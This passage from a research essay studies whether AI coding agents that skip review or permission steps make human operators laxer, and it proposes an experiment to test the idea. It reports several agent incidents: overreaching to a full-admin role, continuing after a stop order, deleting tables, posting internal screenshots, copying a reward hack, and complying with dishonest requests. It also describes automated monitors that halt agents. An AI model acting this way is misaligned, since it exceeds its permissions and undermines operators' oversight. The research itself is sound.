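
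Such lapses seem to be common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are probably harmless. Users push back when a question seems to deserve thought, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

In a more revealing test, 1,053 paid software testers each received a request partway through their session that displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more other requests. They were working in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than in their own code. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of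 the same commands.

Many users avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with them switched off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned them off because the interruptions slowed their work. Their agents had access to live databases, and two agents deleted tables there. The developers had created those tables for temporary use and meant to rebuild them, though the deletions looked alarming in the logs. Their organisation found that the agents had acted with authorisation and that no data was lost.

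This is a single anonymised case, but it complicates premise 4. An operator who read only the log might wrongly conclude that an agent had broken a rule without consequences, and might then break the same rule.

Operators can also mistake an agent's lapse for a person's. In one incident described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, coding agents posted internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. Anyone who came across the posts would have seen a colleague's name, and might have been influenced as much as if that colleague had posted them.

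Operators now see fewer permission requests than they did a year ago. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default on several of its plans with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check caught it. An operator who hears of this learns that the agent overreached, but also that the rule was still enforced.

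Even without such a check, an operator with several agents sees little of what each one does. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions running and checks on them only when he needs to. However, he personally reviews work that affects other teams, such as reviews that Claude writes on his behalf. This is consistent with relaxing a procedure when the risk is mostly his own and following it when others could suffer.

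### Shutdown: different duties

An agent's example should matter least for shutdown, because the agent and the operator rarely have the same duty. The operator must stop a process when an alarm sounds, while the agent must stop when told to. *Scheming in the wild* describes a coding agent that kept taking actions after its user told it to stop. This was a serious failure, but it didn't show the user anyone ignoring an alarm. Seeing such a failure might instead make an operator more cautious, or convince them that trying to stop the agent is useless.

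Operators also see few shutdowns. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 of the tens of millions of coding runs inside OpenAI over five months set off a moderate alert, and that many of those came from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one run in 10,000. An operator who sees an alarm once a year cannot learn from daily repetition, but might remember a single ignored alarm.

Some of the work is also moving away from operators. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) reports that such changes were made partly because an alert had failed to produce the expected stop. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can also pause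 or end an agent's activity automatically, and may sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Frequent false alarms could lead operators to ignore real ones, but the operators would then be reacting to the alarm's record rather than the agent's conduct.

The agent's example would matter more if it shared monitoring duty with the operator. Suppose the payments team's agent monitors the system at night and the operator takes over in the morning. If the log shows that the agent dismissed six alarms without investigating them, the operator sees the same record that a lax human colleague would have left.

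### Why the approval data can't show copying

The figures on approvals and reviews show that people often follow these procedures loosely. The figures can't show that people learned this from an agent or from one another, because nobody varied what the operators saw others do.

The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% is more likely to come from what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, than from copying a lax colleague. Anthropic describes no such colleague, and each tester saw only one dangerous command. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. If a team's standards slipped in the same way after an agent arrived, the team could easily blame the agent's example.

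Other patterns are just as ambiguous. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A spreading norm could explain this growth, but the share could also rise without users influencing one another, because anyone who writes such a rule once is counted from then on. The three developers who turned off their agents' requests may have copied one another, or each may have lost patience separately. People may also check less because they trust the agent, or because they think someone else is responsible.

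The nearly equal rates of human participation on GitHub also do not prove that agents do no harm. If agents had made everyone on a project laxer about reviewing both people's and agents' changes, both rates could have fallen and still matched. To detect this, researchers would need to know how each project reviewed people's changes before the agents arrived. Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

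### An illustration with 400 reviews

Suppose that the operators at a company make 400 changes a week that require review, and that they work beside an agent that visibly skips it. Let w be the weight of the agent's example relative to a person's. In the traffic light task, one human rule-breaker among several peers lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, so the number of extra reviews that operators skip each week would be:

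400 × 0.08 × w = 32w

| Weight of the agent's example (w) | Change in skipped reviews per week |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same as a person's) | 32 more |
| 0.5 (half a person's) | 16 more |
| 0 (operators ignore it) | None |
| −0.25 (operators become stricter) | 8 fewer |

If operators took the agent's lapses as a warning and became more careful, w would be negative. In the road-crossing experiment, the robots had roughly 35% to 60% as much influence as people, which would imply 11 to 19 extra skipped reviews.

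This is an illustration and not a forecast. It assumes that:

- the result of a short online task with a pointless rule carries over to a procedure that protects customers
- every operator notices the agent's lapses and knows that the rule covers the agent
- operators are able to skip any of the 400 reviews
- the effect neither fades nor grows over time, and operators don't go on to copy one another
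- compliance falls by the same number of percentage points however high it was to begin with

The last assumption makes a large difference. In the traffic light task, the drop from 77% to 69% reduced the odds of complying by about a third. If the agent's example reduced the odds by the same proportion in a team that sends 95% of its changes to review, compliance would fall to about 92.7%. With w = 1, that would mean about nine extra skipped reviews a week instead of 32, or about two if the team started at 99%.

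The number of extra skipped reviews also depends on how many operators notice the agent's lapses. If those who notice make only 100 of the 400 changes, each figure in the table falls by three quarters, and w = 0.5 gives four extra skipped reviews instead of 16.

On the smaller payments team, people make about 40 of the 100 changes each week, and the agent pushes the other 60 without review. Even if the agent's example influenced engineers as much as a person's, an eight-point drop in their review rate would add only about three unreviewed changes a week to the agent's 60. Unless the effect grows over time or spreads among engineers, most of the team's unreviewed changes would still come from the agent.

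## Other reasons for skipping a procedure, and an experiment that would tell them apart

Suppose the payments team's engineers sent 95% of their own changes to review before the agent arrived, and send 85% six months later. They may have copied the agent, but several other explanations fit the same figures, and a manager who picks the wrong one may choose a useless remedy. For example, labelling the agent's pushes more clearly in the log won't help engineers who have no time to read it.

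The possible explanations differ on whether compliance would also have fallen beside an agent that always waited for review. If engineers copy the agent, or draw conclusions from what it gets away with, a careful agent would not have changed their habits. But if they feel less responsible or less closely watched with any agent around, a careful agent could have lowered compliance as much as a careless one. In the equation for cooperation games, the first case corresponds to a high b and the second to a lower a.

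### Conclusions that operators draw from the agent's lapses

An operator who sees hundreds of unreviewed changes go live without trouble may decide that review prevents nothing, as in the normalization of deviance. They should then see skipping review as less dangerous, without changing their estimate of how many colleagues wait for it. Skipped reviews should mostly involve changes like the ones the agent made without trouble, and an outage caused by an unreviewed push should quickly make the operator careful again. Telling them that the review rule never applied to the agent should make little difference, because the agent's unreviewed changes still caused no trouble.

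Alternatively, the operator may decide that nobody enforces the rule. In the traffic light task of Gächter and colleagues, a likely penalty raised compliance, while an unlikely one barely did. Losing faith in enforcement should therefore change an operator's behaviour only if they previously thought a penalty was likely. If nobody on the team has ever got into trouble for skipping review, the operator learns nothing new about enforcement when the agent skips it and goes unpunished.

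If operators skip procedures because they have lost faith in enforcement, a manager who publicly corrects the agent's lapse should largely undo the damage. Operators who are copying a norm might recover less, because the lapse still happened. There is a hint of this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, where most AI agents copied a colleague's cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. People may take more notice of such a label, but a correction still might not cancel the effect of the example.

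### Feeling less responsible

An operator who works with an agent may feel that skipping a procedure is partly somebody else's doing. The most dramatic evidence comes from people who let machines act for them. In the experiments reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it, and their honesty depended on how they instructed the machine:

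| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine exactly what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had nearly 600 participants. A second, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. The researchers explain the results by saying that vague instructions let people get a dishonest result without asking for one. Copying can't explain these results, because the machine gave participants no example to follow and did only what they had set it up to do.

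An operator could do something similar by telling the agent to "get this live by five" and leaving it to work out how. The operator's own record would stay clean while the number of unreviewed changes rose. A study that counted only the changes operators push themselves would miss this.

It is less clear that people ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people to. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from human agents. The agents differed mainly in how often they obeyed. GPT-4 complied with 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, and human agents with 42%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary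 of the research. An operator might be just as willing to ask a junior colleague to skip review, but the colleague might refuse.

People may also take less care when they share a task with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had already inspected. Late in the session, the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of each board, so the students with a robot seem to have looked without paying as much attention. Similarly, a software reviewer might open every file and still approve a bug. But the robot had marked every earlier defect correctly, so the students may simply have trusted it.

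When researchers ask people directly about responsibility, the results often show the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people across four studies a story about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, without revealing which member was at fault. Participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being the human member themselves. The results suggest that people see an AI as less free to act differently, and so less responsible for what happened.

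Other work is less reassuring. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes AI systems as potentially convenient targets for blame, since they don't suffer from it as a person would. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people felt less responsible for an outcome when a virtual agent could also act. These findings could all be right, because Nyilasy and colleagues asked about a mistake that had already happened, whereas Dolan's participants were still working on a task. An engineer might feel little responsibility while pushing a fix on Thursday and skip the review, then accept all the blame for the outage on Friday, when it is too late to affect that decision.

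A group can also neglect safety without a rule-breaker to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this in teams made up entirely of AI agents. The study gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight others that each wrote part of a program. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases, but also set a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

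With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about five for the two least capable. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for most of the gap, but they explained the gap less clearly in a second task, recommending news articles.

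These results are about AI agents and can't show how human engineers behave, but they give researchers a reason to record separately whether operators look for a problem, find it and act on it. An operator who never looks may feel that checking is someone else's job, while one who finds a fault and pushes anyway has made a different kind of decision.

### Fewer onlookers, too much trust and too much work

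People may behave worse around a machine because it can't think badly of them. In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo asked 128 people to imagine that a pricing error had given them an extra £200 off a computer. Participants were more inclined to keep the money when dealing with an AI agent (an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale) than with a human employee (4.7). They expected to feel less judged by the AI, which statistically accounted for the difference. A follow-up suggested that feeling unjudged mattered most for people who cared less about being moral and thought the company wouldn't notice.

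The evidence is modest because it concerns intentions in an imaginary situation, and the main differences only just reached statistical significance. Espartel and colleagues also studied customers, not coworkers. If the explanation does apply to the payments team, the drop in compliance should depend on how many human onlookers the operator loses. Replacing a colleague with an agent would reduce compliance however well the agent behaved, but adding an agent to an otherwise unchanged team would not. A log that lets managers see who skipped review should help in either case.

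Too much trust in automation should mainly affect how closely operators check the agent's work, rather than whether they send their own work to review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults were hidden, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Participants failed to fix these faults in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

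A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden fault came right after a fault that the checks had exposed, participants dealt with it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

If complacency is the cause, operators should be least careful with an agent that seems to work perfectly, and more careful for a while after an agent causes an outage. Under norm-copying, an agent that follows the rules should not make operators less careful. Complacency resembles the behaviour of drivers who follow automated cars more closely because the cars seem predictable.

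An engineer who used to review ten changes a week and now has 70 may skip steps just to keep up, whatever they believe about the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved actions that users had let agents take without asking. Some users accepted this risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. If overload explains the payments team's lapses, compliance should recover when the workload falls, even if the agent keeps skipping review.

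However, fewer requests don't always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Others could set rules in advance to allow an action, forbid it or have the agent ask. They received 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet about 60% of the seven went through, mostly because people approved them when asked. The number of requests can't explain this difference. Perhaps the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

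### Why compliance might stay the same or rise

Operators may think the review rule was never meant for software. They would then learn nothing from the agent's pushes about how people should behave, and their beliefs about their human colleagues should stay the same.

People seem to judge machines by different standards, but not always more lenient ones. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Antoniou, 2026), people judged decisions about dividing money. When the recipient had no say, they rated a machine's offers as less appropriate than a person's. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes mixed evidence on AI systems that break moral norms. Some studies found that people judged them less harshly than humans, while others found that people blamed them as much or more. A manager therefore can't assume that engineers will see the agent as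 exempt from safety procedures.

Operators might also become stricter to make up for an unreliable teammate. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) studied people who were each responsible for one part of a task but could also help with their teammates' parts. All the teammates were algorithms that behaved the same way, but some had human-like features and others were clearly labelled as artificial. Participants put about 50% more effort into helping the teammates labelled as artificial than the human-like ones.

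An engineer might similarly go back and review the changes the agent pushed without approval. But Getu and colleagues measured help with a teammate's work, not compliance with a rule about one's own work. An engineer could check the agent's changes and still push their own fix without review because it was late in the day.

Extra effort can also hurt a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people made more control movements when working with an AI than when working only with humans, although the AI was about as active as a human teammate. The extra movements seemed to contribute to the team's worse results.

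People may also replace one kind of check with another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. So counting only formal approvals could overstate how much oversight a team has lost.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by varying what the agent does and what people know about it. Participants would run a simulated payments system and earn money for publishing fixes quickly. The rules would require them to wait for a second person's approval, which would cost them about half their possible earnings. Skipping this step would usually do no harm, but would occasionally break the system and cancel a donation to charity.

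As in the traffic light task, participants would work alone in the first round, see other operators' behaviour in the second and work alone again in the third. In the second round, everyone would see the records of four people who always waited for approval. The groups would differ in whether they also saw a fifth operator, and in what that operator did:

| Group | Fifth operator | Extra information |
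|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | A person who waits | None |
| 3 | A person who skips review | None |
| 4 | An AI agent that waits | None |
| 5 | An AI agent that skips review | None |
| 6 | An AI agent that skips review | The review rule doesn't apply to AI agents |
| 7 | An AI agent that skips review | A manager reversed the change and removed the agent's permission to skip review |

The records should come from real people and a real AI agent. Researchers could collect many of each and select pairs that match in choices and timing. Then only the label would differ, and nobody would have to deceive participants. Suri and colleagues made a similar comparison by attributing the same rule to either ChatGPT or a person.

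All seven groups would have the same workload and the same four human colleagues, so neither overload nor a loss of onlookers could explain a difference between them. The remaining explanations predict different patterns in how often participants wait for approval of their own fixes:

| Explanation | AI waits, compared with no fifth operator | AI skips review, compared with AI waits | Effect of saying the AI is exempt | Effect of saying its lapse was corrected |
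|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants copy a norm | Little change | Lower | Drop shrinks | Drop may shrink |
| Review looks unnecessary | Little change | Lower | Drop remains | Drop mostly remains |
| Nobody seems to enforce the rule | Little change | Lower | Drop shrinks | Drop disappears |
| Participants feel less responsible | Lower | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Participants already think machines are exempt | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
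| Participants compensate for the AI | Little change | Higher | Rise remains | Rise shrinks |

Norm-copying and lost faith in enforcement are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict a drop in compliance that shrinks when participants learn that the agent is exempt or that a manager corrected it. Researchers could tell everyone the exact chance of an inspection and the exact penalty. Participants would then learn nothing about enforcement from seeing the agent go unpunished, so any remaining drop would need another explanation. Researchers could also state how often unreviewed changes break the system, so that participants had no reason to infer the risk from seeing the agent skip review without causing a failure. Operators at work rarely know these figures, so a second version should leave them out and measure how much the drop grows.

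### What to measure besides compliance

Researchers should ask participants to estimate what percentage of other operators wait for approval, with separate estimates for people and AI agents, and pay them for accuracy. If seeing the agent skip review lowers participants' estimates for people, they have treated its behavior as evidence about their human colleagues. If only their estimates for AI agents fall but they skip review more often, then either they count the agent among those whose example they follow, or something other than a descriptive norm explains the increase.

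Researchers could measure normative beliefs by reusing the appropriateness ratings from the traffic light task, and perceived risk by asking participants how many of 1,000 unreviewed changes would break the system. Questions about enforcement and personal responsibility would help test the other explanations.

Asking participants about their colleagues before the task could remind them of the norm, but if asked afterwards, those who skipped review have a motive to say that it is useless or that everyone skips it. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking different people who had seen the same records, as Gächter and colleagues did for several of their measures. They would then have to compare average beliefs and compliance between groups, because they couldn't link one person's beliefs to that person's behaviour.

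Two additions to the experiment would catch lapses that the main measure misses. Participants could review a change by the agent that contains a hidden fault, which would show whether they trust the agent too much. In a final round, they could let the agent publish a fix for them, with instructions as vague as they liked. If they wait for approval of their own fixes but let the agent publish without approval, their compliance has fallen even though their own record doesn't show it.

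### How many participants it would take

The required sample depends on how large a difference the experiment must detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares who comply in the two groups. Entering the traffic light task's figures, 77% with no peers in view and 69% after one rule-breaker, gives:

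7.85 × (0.177 + 0.214) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 480 people per group

This is a cautious target. If compliance instead fell by the 11.5 points estimated for a careful team of four, from 83% to 71.5%, about 205 people per group would be enough.

An AI agent may have less influence than a person, and detecting a smaller difference requires a much larger sample. If the agent had half as much influence, 73% of participants would comply after seeing it skip review.

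| Question | Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does a human rule-breaker lower compliance? | 77% against 69% | About 480 |
| Does an AI rule-breaker lower compliance? | 77% against 73% | About 1,840 |
| Do people comply more after seeing an AI break the rule than after seeing a person do so? | 73% against 69% | About 2,000 |
| Does an AI's example have less influence than a person's? | A drop of 4 points against a drop of 8 | About 3,750 |

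An experiment with 480 people per group would therefore have only about a 30% chance of detecting the AI's effect. If it found no effect, researchers could not conclude that operators ignore AI agents. Bicchieri and colleagues' comparison of ingroup and outgroup rule-breakers in the Y task had the same limitation.

The last two questions in the table sound alike but need different comparisons. If 73% comply after seeing an AI skip review and 69% after seeing a person do so, the reason may be that the AI's example has less influence, or that participants are more careful around any AI, including one that follows the rule. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the drop from group 4 to group 5 with the drop from group 2 to group 3. This involves four uncertain percentages instead of two, so it needs many more people, about 15,000 across the four groups. Gächter and colleagues had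 14,034 in all their experiments combined.

Data from the first round could reduce these sample sizes, because they show how often each participant complies before seeing what anyone else does. If first-round and second-round behaviour correlate at r, adjusting for first-round behaviour multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 would cut the sample by a quarter, from 2,000 to 1,500 per group. Researchers could also save money by first testing whether an AI rule-breaker has any effect, and running the larger comparison only if it does.

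A study of real teams would need more people, because colleagues influence one another and face the same deadlines. If researchers assigned whole teams of five to each condition and the correlation between teammates' behaviour was 0.1, the sample would have to be 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large. The basic comparison would then need about 670 engineers, or roughly 135 teams, in each condition.

No responsible company would let an agent skip review of a live payments system just to see whether its engineers did the same. But some companies will discover that their agents can already skip review, and will remove that permission at different times for different teams' agents. Researchers could then compare how often engineers themselves follow the review procedure in teams that have made the change and teams that haven't yet. The new control would have to apply only to the agents, because engineers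 who can no longer skip review will comply whatever they believe.
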